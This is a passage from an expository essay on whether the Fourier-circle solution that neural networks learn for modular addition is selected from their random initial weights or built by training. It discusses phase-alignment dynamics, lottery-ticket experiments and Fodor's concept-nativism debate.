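$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,$$

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.)

In the first two equations, growth depends on alignment. When $D$ is near zero, $\cos D$ is near 1 and both magnitudes grow at nearly full speed. At a quarter turn, $\cos D$ is zero and growth stops; beyond that, $\cos D$ is negative and the magnitudes shrink. In the third equation, $D$ moves towards zero, faster when the magnitudes are larger, so growth and alignment reinforce each other. A wave that is exactly upside down would stay so, because $\sin \pi$ is zero, but any displacement starts it turning.

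Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, one with $D = 0.1$ (about 6 degrees) and the other with $D = 1.5$ (about 86 degrees). The ratio of their initial growth rates is $\cos 0.1$ to $\cos 1.5$, or about 14 to 1. The second frequency soon turns into alignment and starts to grow quickly too, but it never catches up, because growth depends on the size already reached. Solving the equations for this case shows that when the first frequency's output magnitude has reached ten times its starting value, the second's has only tripled. When the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown about fourfold.

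$D$ is an angle, so a value just below a full turn is also close to alignment. The distance from alignment is therefore the smaller of $D$ and $2\pi - D$. The main text defines it as the larger, which would rank the tickets in reverse, but the proof uses the smaller.

He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, the one closest to alignment comes to dominate, with probability approaching 1 as $p$ grows. This takes time at most on the order of $\log p/(p\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the common starting magnitude.

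This result supports the selection view by giving a specific forecast for every neuron, using only that neuron's random weights and an addition table. The equations also imply that if a frequency's input magnitude $\alpha$ is zero, both magnitudes stay constant, so training can't introduce a frequency that the input weights lack.

### How far the proof reaches

In ordinary random weights, the magnitudes are not equal. In these equations, doubling both magnitudes of a ticket makes it develop twice as fast throughout. In the example above, the badly aligned frequency wins if both its magnitudes start about 20 per cent larger, and random magnitudes within a neuron often differ by more than that.

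He and colleagues allow for this in their wider claim that the winner has the largest magnitudes and the smallest misalignment. That claim identifies the winner only when one frequency has both advantages. Otherwise, predicting the winner requires solving the equations for each ticket. Their experiments agree with the general pattern. One plot shows all the frequencies in a single neuron, where the winner started with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment. Another shows how the magnitude reached after a fixed time depends on the starting values. A count of how often the rule correctly predicts the winner across hundreds of neurons would be stronger evidence.

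The other assumptions are also restrictive. The proof covers neurons that square their input, and He and colleagues report that such networks often train badly in practice. A few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the others and dominate the output, the same runaway growth but between neurons rather than within one. Their main experiments use ReLU, for which the separation of frequencies holds only approximately. After 30,000 steps, one ReLU neuron that started with frequency 1 alone had small waves at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights, so training had added frequencies that were absent at initialization. They calculate that, for a large modulus, the push towards a multiple $r$ of the original frequency weakens as $1/r^2$.

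The analysis also covers only early training, while the network still gives all answers nearly equal probability, and it leaves out weight decay. It assumes that the network trains on all $p^2$ pairs, so it does not cover grokking. With some pairs missing, the sums that keep the frequencies separate no longer cancel exactly, so the separation is only approximate.

He and colleagues study grokking only by experiment. During memorization, they saw all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different speeds, much as in the lottery. This suggests a similar process, but no theorem connects the starting tickets to the frequencies left after grokking. The best evidence about which frequencies survive comes from Ding and colleagues, who held out a fifth of the pairs and found that a frequency's starting strength affects its chance of surviving but does not determine whether it survives.

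### Who gets the credit for alignment?

Phase alignment is the hardest part of the solution for selectionists to attribute to initialization, because it is a relation between the phases of two layers, and those phases are independent in a random network.

Supporters of this view argue most strongly from the number of frequencies in each neuron. Almost every random neuron contains at least one wave that is nearly aligned between the two layers. Any one wave's misalignment is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 180 degrees, but the smallest of many is usually small. With $p = 23$ there are 11 frequencies, and the best-aligned wave is off by 15 degrees on average. With $p = 113$ there are 56, and the average falls to about 3 degrees. On this view, training selects that wave, strengthens it and removes the remaining misalignment.

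Constructionists can answer with another theorem of He and colleagues. It concerns neurons that start with a single frequency, equal input and output magnitudes, and random phases. Such a neuron has only one ticket, so there is nothing to select. The theorem says that its phases align anyway, from practically any starting point. For as long as the weights stay small, the misalignment obeys

$$\sin D(t) = \frac{\sin D(0)}{R\,(2R^2 - 1)},$$

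where $R$ is the output magnitude divided by its starting value. By the time the output magnitude has doubled, $R = 2$ and the denominator is 14, which puts $D$ within about 4 degrees of zero however badly the neuron began. Alignment is therefore complete while the weights are still small. Experiments with single-frequency neurons showed the same thing, with the phases coming together first and the magnitudes shooting up afterwards.

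Training turns the input-layer and output-layer phases in opposite directions until $2\phi$ matches $\psi$, so a trained wave keeps its frequency but generally not its starting phase. If the starting phases are random, the final input phases are still spread evenly around the circle in the infinite-width limit, as majority voting requires.

A selectionist might object that single-frequency neurons are artificial, because in an ordinary neuron the winning frequency often starts close to alignment and training has little to correct. The objection is fair when the magnitudes are equal, but when they vary, a large but poorly aligned frequency can win, and training then has much more to correct. The contributions of initialization and training therefore differ from neuron to neuron, and a researcher could measure them by recording how misaligned each eventual winner is before the first training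 step.

But even a perfectly aligned ticket is aligned only for a particular table of answers. Suppose the task were $x + y + 1$ instead of $x + y$, with the same random weights. Every correct answer moves up by one place, so the output wave has to shift by one place too, which at frequency $k$ is an angle of $360k/p$ degrees. With $p = 113$, a wave of frequency 14 that was perfectly aligned for the old task is about 45 degrees out for the new one, and a wave of frequency 52 is about 166 degrees out. The ranking of the tickets changes, and in many neurons a different frequency wins. Selectionists can accept this, since selection always needs something to do the selecting, but they have to grant that the winner depends on the table of answers as well as the random weights.

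## The nativist view that training adds nothing new in kind

Constructionists and selectionists disagree about where a trained network's circles come from. Nativists think the answer matters less than it seems, because the architecture allowed for the circles before the first update. On their view, even if training assembled the circles from scratch, it only moved the network from one available setting of its weights to another.

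The best-known argument for a view like this is Fodor's, which is about people. He defended it for more than thirty years, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), a long 1981 essay and *LOT 2* (2008). In the essay, he concluded that virtually every concept corresponding to a single word is innate, including the concept of a carburettor. Few of his colleagues agreed, but Laurence and Margolis complain in *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002) that many of them dismissed the conclusion without finding the faulty step in the argument.

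### Fodor's argument

Fodor illustrates the argument with a common kind of psychology experiment. An experimenter invents a word, "flurg", and asks a subject to sort cards by whether they are flurg, telling her after each card whether she was right. She may first guess that flurg cards are the ones with circles, then settle on the green ones. By the end she knows what "flurg" means. But she needed the concept GREEN to make the successful guess and to see that the cards supported it, so she can't have acquired GREEN from the experiment.

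The general argument has four steps:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and confirm it from experience.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts she already has.
3. A primitive concept is not composed of other concepts, so a hypothesis that says what it applies to has to use that very concept.
4. Therefore nobody can learn a primitive concept.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses. Fodor points out that people could acquire a concept without learning it, for example through brain surgery or a blow to the head. In learning, the experience provides evidence about what the concept applies to, and he knows of no process except hypothesis testing that uses experience in this way. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) compares the conclusion to the fact that nothing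 you write in Python will let Python express something it could not express before.

The 1981 essay adds the empirical premise that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are primitive, because attempts to define them keep failing. For example, defining "paint" as "cover with paint" fails because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders hasn't painted them. Requiring a person who does it on purpose doesn't solve the problem, since Michelangelo covered the Sistine ceiling with paint on purpose but was painting a picture on it, not the ceiling itself.

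Fodor later decided that his argument didn't need this premise. At a symposium transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he argued that anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of it. To learn BACHELOR by confirming that it applies to unmarried men, a learner has to think about being an unmarried man, and so must already have the concept. *LOT 2* makes the same argument about GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and concludes that people cannot learn any concept, primitive or complex. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *LOT 2* finds the same objection in nineteenth-century philosophers such as Frege and Sigwart, and quotes a comparison with looking for your spectacles while wearing them.

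Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the example of a dancer who works out a long routine by watching her classmates. She puts together a version, corrects her mistakes and watches again, until she spots the one move she had missed. She assembles the concept of the whole routine only then, after weighing the evidence. This seems right for complex concepts, but it doesn't help with primitive ones, because the dancer already had a concept for each move.

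Fodor thought a concept could be neither learned nor innate, since experience might trigger it without being evidence for it. In *LOT 2* he suggests that people first learn a stereotype, a rough picture of typical examples, which the brain then automatically converts into a concept. In Rule and Piantadosi's description of the proposal, the brain has a set of attractors, states towards which nearby states move, and a stereotype close enough to one of them produces the concept. Fodor thought the initial layout of the attractors was innate.

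### From minds to weights

Each setting $w$ of a network's $n$ weights gives one function $f_w$ from inputs to scores, and the architecture fixes the whole collection of these functions before training:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, f_w : w \in \mathbb{R}^n \,\}.$$

Training takes the weights through a series of settings, each of which gives a function in $\mathcal{F}$. Rule and Piantadosi reject Fodor's conclusion, but they apply his argument to neural networks in a similar way. They treat each setting as a hypothesis about how to get from data to answers, and they grant that changing the weights does not change which hypotheses are available.

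In its strongest form, the nativist position on modular addition holds that training only selects among functions the network could already represent. Gromov wrote one such function by hand, without any training. The position is also consistent with the best evidence for construction. The feature matrix of Mallinar and colleagues started with zeros where the circulant pattern later appeared, but circulant matrices were among those their machine could reach from the beginning.

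Alan Turing raised a similar puzzle in 1950. How can a machine learn if fixed rules describe how it will react to anything that might happen to it? According to Rule and Piantadosi, Turing answered that learning changes a different set of rules, which hold only temporarily. In a neural network, the architecture and update rule stay the same while training changes the weights that determine the network's answers.

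The rest of Fodor's argument transfers less well. The subject who sorted cards used GREEN to state her guess. Gradient descent only adjusts the current weights to reduce the loss, without first stating that the numbers lie on a circle and then checking whether they do. As with the dancer, the evidence for the next version comes from errors in the present one. We can still call each setting of the weights a hypothesis, but training requires no prior concept to state it, so the circularity in Fodor's argument disappears and only the claim about $\mathcal{F}$ is left.

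### What a network could represent and what it does represent

The claim about $\mathcal{F}$ is true, but it cannot explain why one network adds and another does not. Nanda and colleagues' networks had the same set of available functions $\mathcal{F}$ with and without weight decay, and so did the untrained network. Yet apparently only the networks trained with weight decay formed the Fourier circuit.

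Philosophers and psychologists have had a similar argument about children's number concepts. The psychologist Susan Carey holds that children build number concepts they did not have before. The philosopher Georges Rey replied in 2014 that children could express these concepts all along and only had to make them "manifest", or available for use in thought. In his view, learning does not increase what a mind could in principle express, though he accepts that what it can actually use may grow.

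Carey answered that possession in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty". Nobody denies that a concept someone acquires was a possible outcome of their development. Likewise, if "possessing" a representation means only that some setting of the weights would produce it, the untrained network possesses the circle of numbers and every scrambled version of it.

The difference between "could" and "does" also appears within a single training run. Millière and Buckner use the work of Nanda and colleagues to argue against the sceptical view that language models are just giant lookup tables. They grant that the view fits the memorization phase, but argue that the later phases show a transformer learning a general, rule-like algorithm. The architecture did not change between these phases, so a description of $\mathcal{F}$ alone leaves out the change they point to.

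Their conclusion about memorization does not settle where the algorithm came from. Like Nanda and colleagues, they describe grokking as gradual amplification, but they later compare it to a "substantial reorganization" of a model's internal structure, which sounds more like construction. They also observe that the embedding in effect memorizes a rotation for each number, so the general rule still depends on a stored table, though one with 113 entries rather than thousands of separate answers.

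### Fodor's dilemma for connectionism

Fodor also argued directly against neural networks as an explanation of new concepts. Connectionists, who model the mind with such networks, usually say that representations are distributed, meaning that each one is a pattern of activity across many units. Fodor asked what the representations are distributed over. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* reconstructs this challenge as a dilemma.

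If the units are neurons, connectionism only describes how the brain implements representations. Every theory of the mind needs some implementation, so this would not explain where new concepts come from. If the units are themselves representations, each stands for some small feature and the whole pattern stands for a combination of them. Connectionism would then be the old empiricist programme of building new concepts out of existing ones, which Fodor thought had failed.

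Fodor's second option requires parts that were already representations before training began. For modular addition, the only plausible candidates are the one-hot codes, and they contain no circular order. He and colleagues write the network's scores as a sum of contributions from single neurons, each tuned to one frequency, but these neurons don't meet the requirement. Training produces their tuning, and the waves in an untrained neuron don't yet represent anything.

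### Shea's reply

Shea thinks Fodor left out a possibility because of an assumption he never defended. Fodor assumed that whenever a psychological process produces a new representation, the contents of earlier representations must explain the change, much as the content of premises explains why a person draws a conclusion. Shea calls this explanation-by-content.

Without that assumption, the parts of a network that explain how a representation develops need not represent anything in the finished network. Shea's answer to Fodor is therefore that a representation can be a pattern distributed across a whole layer, even though single units and their connections explain how it developed.

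Like Harding's criteria, Shea's account distinguishes carrying information about something from representing it. An untrained unit's activity correlates with many features of the input, but Shea does not count this as representation. On his view, training can turn such information into representation.

His main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to convert English text into speech sounds. Before training, the hidden layer did not group letters in any relevant way. After training, its patterns of activity fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. The input units represented text all along, but the new representation of vowels was not defined in terms of text. The text's only role was to cause activity with correlations that training could use.

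Shea checks this conclusion against two theories of content. On Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, a state represents vowels if it occurs reliably when vowels are present and its other correlations depend on that one, but not the other way round. For example, the vowel pattern may also correlate with certain letter shapes, but only because grouping the vowels was useful for producing the right sounds. On Shea's theory, infotel semantics, a state represents whichever correlated condition explains why training made the network behave as it does. Shea finds that, on both theories, the network represents vowels after training but not before.

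He still has to show that the result is not innate. A newborn about thirty minutes old prefers to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. The infant hasn't had time to learn this, so the information behind the preference must come from evolution. But evolution could not have supplied information about the face of a particular man, John. A baby who later recognises John gets that information by looking at him. This also distinguishes the process from a blow to the head, which might produce the same ability without using any information from John's appearance.

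Shea agrees with Fodor that, for many representations, the contents of earlier ones do not explain how the new ones developed. But Shea thinks Fodor was wrong to infer that these new representations must be innate.

### Shea's conditions applied to modular addition

Shea was not writing about grokking, but his conditions apply well to it. The first is that the network lacks the representation at the start. The one-hot codes already represent the individual numbers, so the hidden layer is a fairer place to test this. Before training, its activity carries information about both inputs but does not systematically group pairs with the same sum, so it does not yet represent the sum.

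After training, Nanda and colleagues' network meets the condition that it represent something new. Its output layer depends on combinations of neurons that take nearly the same values for all 113 ordered pairs of inputs whose sums have the same remainder. Infotel semantics would count these combinations as representing the sum, because the network gets its answers right by keeping track of the sum. Fodor's theory is harder to apply because it requires us to say what would happen to one correlation if another were absent, and Shea admits that such questions rarely have definite answers.

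Shea also requires that the contents of earlier representations do not explain the change. The growth equations of He and colleagues fit this condition closely. They describe how the sizes and phases of waves in the weights affect one another, whether or not the waves represent anything. They apply from the first step of training, when the network cannot yet add.

In Shea's clearest examples, single units do not represent anything even after training. Most neurons in the trained transformer, however, respond to a single frequency, so someone might credit each of them with a small content of its own. Shea allows for cases like this, provided that any existing representations contribute to the development of new ones only as causes.

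The transformer trained on 30 per cent of the table, and countless functions agree with those pairs but differ on the rest. Since it still answered the remaining pairs correctly, something besides the data must have favoured the right function. A nativist could fairly call that an innate bias. But the bias seems to be towards small weights, not towards any particular order of the numbers, since a scrambled table is on average just as easy to learn. The network therefore resembles the baby who learns John's face with general equipment for learning faces, in that it started with the bias but not with the particular circle.

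The most doubtful condition is that the process must be psychological. Shea counts statistical learning as psychological because it extracts information from the environment. A critic could object that the training program, not the network, checks the answers and adjusts the weights. Fodor could then say that the network acquired the representation without learning it. That would determine whether we call the process learning, but the untrained network would still have lacked the representation.

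Shea reports that by 2008 Fodor accepted that some such processes involve no hypothesis testing. Fodor still attributed their results to innate constraints, possibly including the layout of the attractors. In Tian's theory of one kind of network, each neuron climbs an energy function that depends on which pairs of inputs share an answer. Scrambling the table would therefore move the function's single-frequency peaks to waves over the scrambled order. This means the architecture alone does not fix the layout, and Fodor's appeal to innate attractors fails at least for this kind of network.

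### Replies that deny other premises

Laurence and Margolis deny that a learner has to build a new concept from old ones or express it in terms of them. They start from Fodor's own view that DOG represents dogs because dogs reliably bring it to mind. Acquiring the concept then means acquiring whatever mechanism sustains that link. In Rule and Piantadosi's summary of the account, a child who sees an animal with an unfamiliar shape introduces a new mental symbol for its kind and assumes that animals of this kind share some hidden essence. The child's existing concepts can help sustain the link without being part of what DOG means.

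A nativist can reply that the child needs a lot of innate equipment, including a tendency to classify things by shape. This reply is weaker against the adding network, whose training rule has no assumptions about numbers or their order. The nativist can also say, as Rey does, that the child could have expressed DOG all along, but that is the same as the claim about $\mathcal{F}$.

Daniel Weiskopf (2008) argues that a person can think about the things a concept applies to before she has the concept. In Rule and Piantadosi's example of his proposal, a person first thinks of a sandwich only as the thing she had for lunch. She then introduces a new symbol, SANDWICH, that still refers to sandwiches when she has pizza for lunch the next day. But she starts with a description, and an untrained network has no description of a circle or a sum. Weiskopf's proposal therefore gives a reason to doubt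 Fodor's premise but doesn't explain what happens when a network learns modular addition.

Michael Deigan (2022) makes an argument that fits random networks better. He argues that the mere possibility of representing something is not enough for possessing it, because a learner that generates hypotheses at random may be able to hit on a particular one but cannot reliably return to it until it has found and stored it. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did end up with different frequencies when the random seed changed. But the argument applies only where chance plays a part in the selection. Once the random weights and training pairs are set, their full-batch training is deterministic, and a nativist could say that this particular network was always going to reach its frequencies.

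Rule and Piantadosi reject the assumption that acquiring a concept should increase what a mind can express. They argue that people can in principle carry out any computation and so have no expressive power left to gain. A network built for 113 symbols is not a universal computer, but if it is wide enough it can express any table of answers, so training can't add to its expressive power on this task either. A nativist will say this concedes that training adds nothing new in kind, but Rule and Piantadosi conclude that expressive power is the wrong measure of learning.

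They also argue that a concept without a definition can still have internal structure. A character in a text file consists of bits, none of which is a character, and a concept could likewise consist of computations that are not concepts. This counts against Fodor's 1981 premise, but they accept that it doesn't count against his 2008 argument, which doesn't use that premise.

Their third target, the assumption that a mind either has a concept or lacks it, matters most for modular addition. They propose a measure of degree instead:

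$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c).$$

$T(c)$ is the information needed to specify the concept $c$, and $R(c)$ is the part that the learner has to extract from its environment. Word processors illustrate the difference. The text of *The Hobbit* contains an estimated 587,000 bits of information, and a typist using an ordinary word processor has to supply practically all of it. A second word processor can also produce any text, but it has an unlabelled button for each of the book's nineteen chapters. Almost all of the book's information is already built in, so the typist has to supply only the order of the buttons, which takes about 57 bits.

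We can apply the measure roughly to a single circle of 113 numbers. Ignoring the starting point and direction, the symbols can go round a circle in $112!/2$ different orders. To specify one of them takes

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{112!}{2}\right) \approx 605 \text{ bits.}$$

Of these orders, 56 fit the table of sums, one for each frequency. Finding an order that fits takes about 599 bits of information, and choosing among the 56 takes about 6 more. The random starting weights favour no order on average, so the 599 bits have to come from the training pairs. If the random weights determine the frequency, as selectionists claim, the other 6 bits come from them, and the untrained network contains about 1 per cent of the information in the circle. This estimate covers only the order of the symbols, not the later layers that use it.

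A nativist can object that a network might extract information from its training pairs by a brute causal process, without learning anything. Rule and Piantadosi anticipate this objection and reply that Bayesian inference, a standard model of rational learning, changes how probable each hypothesis is, and therefore how much information a learner needs to select it. This reply works for learners whose beliefs change in that way, but gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and does not explicitly assign probabilities to alternatives. For the adding network, then, we can't tell from the 599 bits alone whether it learned the circle from the pairs or the pairs only triggered it.

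## What the random initial weights contain

The solution could be "already there" before training in four senses. The weakest is that some setting of the weights performs modular addition, which Gromov showed by writing one down. The other three are claims about the random initial weights of a particular network. Those weights might contain components of the solution or a subnetwork that performs modular addition, or the untrained network might already be using the circular representation.

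### Waves in random weights

Take a neuron with 113 input weights, each an independent draw from the same normal distribution. All 56 frequencies are present by mathematics alone, and because the weights are random, none has an advantage over another. Each accounts for an average of 1/56 of the variation in the weights, or 1.8 per cent. The strongest of the 56 accounts on average for

$$\frac{1}{56}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{56}\right) \approx 0.082,$$

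or about 8 per cent. In a trained neuron, one frequency accounts for nearly all of it.

The neuron's input and output phases also have to match. The best-aligned of the 56 waves is off by about 3 degrees ($\pi/57$ radians) on average, because 56 random points divide a half-turn into 57 gaps of equal average length.

These facts suggest a way to make an adder without training, starting from a random two-layer network whose neurons square their input. In each neuron, the method keeps the best-aligned frequency, deletes the other 55 from both lists of weights, and gives all the surviving waves the same size. Every neuron then has a single frequency with almost perfectly aligned phases, and the frequencies and phases vary randomly from neuron to neuron. The result is very close to the solution Gromov wrote by hand, so it should work.

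That is inferred from the algebra, not from a reported experiment. We can check it roughly with the formula that He and colleagues derived for a single neuron's contribution to each score. With 512 neurons and $p = 113$, the correct answer's score should exceed each wrong answer's by about seven standard deviations of the noise from the unwanted terms, so mistakes would be extremely rare. The remaining misalignment reduces the signal by less than 1 per cent. The waves do not need to be equal in size, because the lead is still a little over four standard deviations if they keep their random sizes. The closest thing to a test is Swaroop's set of networks built from scratch, which added almost perfectly without being trained on any data.

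If we kept the strongest wave in each neuron rather than the best-aligned one, the network would do no better than guessing. The strongest wave's phases are no better aligned than those of a typical wave, so the neurons would push the output towards unrelated answers. The best-aligned wave is no stronger on average than the rest, so keeping only that wave discards about 98 per cent of the variation in a neuron's input weights.

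The filter strongly illustrates the selectionist view, because the frequencies, the phases and most of the alignment come from the random initial weights, and the filter only removes what obscures them. Gradient descent resembles this filter early in training, because in the growth equations of He and colleagues the best-aligned frequency grows fastest when all the sizes are equal.

### Eight hundred and forty addition tables

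The reply is that the filter uses knowledge of the task. An untrained network has no order of symbols, so whoever applies the filter supplies one by listing the weights from symbol 0 to symbol 112 before looking for waves. The test for alignment also depends on the table of sums.

Other tables would have done just as well. Suppose that the symbols 1 and 3 trade places in addition modulo 7. In the new table, 1 and 1 make 6, because 1 now behaves as 3 used to, and 3 + 3 is 6. The result is still clock arithmetic, on a clock whose face has two of its numbers swapped. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to relabel seven symbols. Multiplying every symbol by the same nonzero number leaves the table unchanged, and there are six such numbers, so each table arises from six different relabellings. That makes 5,040/6 = 840 different tables. For any prime $p$, the number is

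$$\frac{p!}{p-1},$$

which for $p = 113$ is about $2 \times 10^{182}$.

The averages for random weights don't depend on the order in which we list the symbols. If we shuffle a neuron's 113 weights, each frequency still accounts for 1.8 per cent of the variation on average, and the best-aligned one is still off by about 3 degrees. A researcher could therefore fit the filter to any other table and expect to extract an adder for it equally well from the same random network.

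Random initial weights don't favour the true table. If we rank the 840 tables for $p = 7$ by how well a random network would compute each one after filtering, every table is equally likely to come first because the initial weights are symmetric. The true table would come first in about one network out of 840, and with 113 symbols it would practically never come first.

The random network contains the wrong waves in exactly the same sense as the right ones, and finding the right ones requires knowing the table. This weakens the selectionist reply that the network only has to contain the right waves, not favor them. However, work by Ding and colleagues and by He and colleagues indicates that, once the table is fixed, the initial weights affect which frequencies dominate after training. This supports the claim that components of the solution were there at the start, if "components" means particular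 frequencies, but it doesn't support the claim that the order of the numbers was there.

### Subnetworks that work without training

A subnetwork has to meet a higher standard. Deleting a connection is cruder than removing a wave, which slightly changes every weight in a list. Machine learning researchers use the term "strong lottery ticket" for a subnetwork that works with its random weights unchanged, since an ordinary lottery ticket still needs training.

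Strong tickets exist for other tasks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes untrained networks that recognize handwritten digits with 80 per cent accuracy once some of their connections are deleted. Guessing would give about 10 per cent. To decide which connections to keep in the untrained network, the experimenters trained a copy and chose those whose weights ended up large without changing sign.

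*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) introduced edge-popup, a method that needs no trained copy of the network. Each connection has a fixed random weight and a score that gradient descent adjusts, and the network uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), researchers used edge-popup to find a subnetwork of a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, that matched a smaller trained one, ResNet-34.

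Theorems guarantee that such subnetworks exist if the random network is wide enough. A typical proof starts with a target network whose weights are known and approximates each weight separately. Suppose a target connection has weight 0.2. In the random network, several two-step paths link the same input and output, each through a different hidden neuron, and the weight of a path is the product of its two random weights. If four paths have weights 0.5, −0.7, −0.31 and 0.12, keeping only the first and third gives a total of 0.19. Each extra path doubles the number of possible combinations, so a fairly small number of paths is enough to get close to any target.

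Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended these results to transformers without normalization layers. They also state the earlier result for one ordinary layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs. A random two-layer network can imitate it to within an error of $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if its hidden layer has at least

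$$n \ge C\, d_1 \log\frac{2 d_1 d_2}{\epsilon}$$

neurons. With 113 inputs, 512 outputs and an error of 0.01, this comes to about 1,840 times $C$. The theorem does not give a value for the constant $C$, so it can't tell us whether a network of the size that researchers train on modular addition is wide enough.

The theorem holds for any target network of the right size, including one that computes any of the relabelled tables. A very wide random network therefore contains a subnetwork for the true table and for each of the others. At that width, saying that a working subnetwork is "already there" implies little more than that the architecture can express the solution, so the theorem does little to support the selectionist view. Finding such a subnetwork in a narrow network, where no theorem guarantees it, would be more informative.

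The proofs also don't show how to find the right deletions. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) regard this as the central difficulty. They tested several methods on random networks with three hidden layers of 256 neurons that sorted pictures of clothes into ten categories. Deleting 90 per cent of the connections at random gave an accuracy of 8.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. Edge-popup deleted the same share and reached 77.7 per cent. Their own refinement of it reached 82.7 per cent after deleting 81 per cent. Every method started from the same random weights, so the difference in accuracy comes from the search for deletions.

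Edge-popup's search is a form of training. It raises a connection's score when using the connection would reduce the loss on the training examples, so it relies on the same examples and the same kind of error signal as ordinary gradient descent.

### Lottery tickets for modular addition

Minegishi and colleagues applied these ideas to addition modulo 67, training on 40 per cent of 2,211 unordered pairs of numbers. Their network gives each number an embedding of 500 entries, adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through 48 ReLU neurons.

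They first trained the network until it generalized. They then deleted the 60 per cent of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their initial random values, and trained again. The pattern of deletions is called a mask. In the second run, accuracy on unseen pairs rose at almost the same time as training accuracy had in the full network, so most of the delay disappeared. The same happened with a small transformer and with other modular operations.

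Neither smaller weights nor fewer connections alone explained why the pruned network generalized sooner. The pruned network starts with a smaller total weight, so Minegishi and colleagues shrank the weights of a full network to match, but it still generalized much later. To test whether having fewer connections was enough, they pruned untrained networks to the same degree with SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, three standard methods that choose connections by a formula applied to the initial weights. All three did worse than leaving the network whole, and some did worse than deleting connections at random.

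Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a good structure is what matters, and that the network discovers it as it groks. This leaves open whether the structure was already in the initial weights. In another experiment that helps answer this question, they made a new mask every 2,000 epochs during the first run and tested each one on the initial weights. Networks retrained with masks from before epoch 25,000 did not fully generalize, and their accuracy corresponded to that of the original network when the mask was made. Networks retrained with later masks generalized completely.

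The starting weights were the same each time, so the improvement must have come from the masks, which improved because of training. Masks taken after generalization have periodic patterns that match the waves in the trained weights, whereas the masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow have none. Applying a mask with these patterns to the starting weights therefore introduces structure learned during training. The retrained network had visible waves in its weights by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random.

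*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* argues that for some kinds of mask, "masking is training", which could explain this case. If training shrinks a weight almost to zero and the mask then deletes it, the mask has moved the weight in the same direction as training did. In the experiments of Minegishi and colleagues, weight decay does much of this shrinking. They found that after they deleted 81 per cent of the weights, the network generalized without weight decay, presumably because the mask had already removed the weights that weight decay would have shrunk.

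The initial values may still matter, because the mask may work only with the random weights it came from, as selectionists would expect. Applying the mask to a fresh set of random weights would test this. If the network still learned quickly, the mask alone would contain the structure; otherwise, the original weights would also contribute to the fast learning.

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether pruning alone could produce a network that adds. They started with a network that had already memorized its training pairs and pruned it with edge-popup, leaving every weight unchanged. The resulting subnetwork reached 92 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs after 2,000 epochs. Swaroop's extraction suggests that memorization leaves usable waves behind, so the pruning probably had a good deal to uncover. The result supports the view that structure precedes generalization, but it is not evidence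 about the random initial weights, because training had already changed them.

### The missing experiment

The next step is to run edge-popup on an untrained network, using only part of the addition table, and test the result on the remaining pairs. No one appears to have published this experiment for modular addition, so the third sense of "already there" remains an open question for networks of ordinary width.

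High accuracy on the training pairs would be weak evidence that the subnetwork adds, because a mask, like weights, could in principle memorize the answers. In the network of Minegishi and colleagues, a mask makes a yes-or-no choice for each of the 57,500 weights in the embedding and first hidden layer alone, while writing out the answers to all 2,211 pairs takes only about 13,400 bits. Fitting a mask to randomly scrambled answers would measure how much it can memorize, but only accuracy on unseen pairs would show that the subnetwork adds.

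The experiment would also need relabelled tables as controls. By symmetry, pruning would do equally well on them when averaged over many random networks, but this average doesn't show what a single network contains. Suppose that one random network yielded a good adder for the true table and for each of a hundred relabelled ones, with a different mask each time. The masks would then contain the order of the numbers, which the search would have got from the training pairs.

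The same experiment could still support the selectionist view. A researcher could train a second copy of the network in the usual way, starting from the same random weights, and compare its key frequencies with those of the pruned copy. If the frequencies matched despite the different procedures, this would be good evidence that the initial weights had determined them. Nanda and colleagues observed grokking when they trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the table, and it came later with the smaller shares. If pruning succeeded with far fewer pairs, then getting a solution from random weights would require less data than ordinary training suggests.

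### Random layers between trained ones

The last of the four senses is that the untrained network already uses the representation. Its answers are no better than guesses, but that doesn't rule this out, because the middle of the network might compute the sum without the output layer being able to decode it.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial values and trained only some of the parts around them. The frozen layers contain about 25 million weights and have a width of 1,024, meaning that each outputs 1,024 numbers per input position. The modulus was 199, and the training set was 95 per cent of the arithmetic table. The table below gives the median accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

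| Parts trained | Training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 47.9 | 0.4 |
| Embeddings of symbols and positions | 68.3 | 1.2 |
| Embeddings of symbols, and output layer | 100 | 100 |

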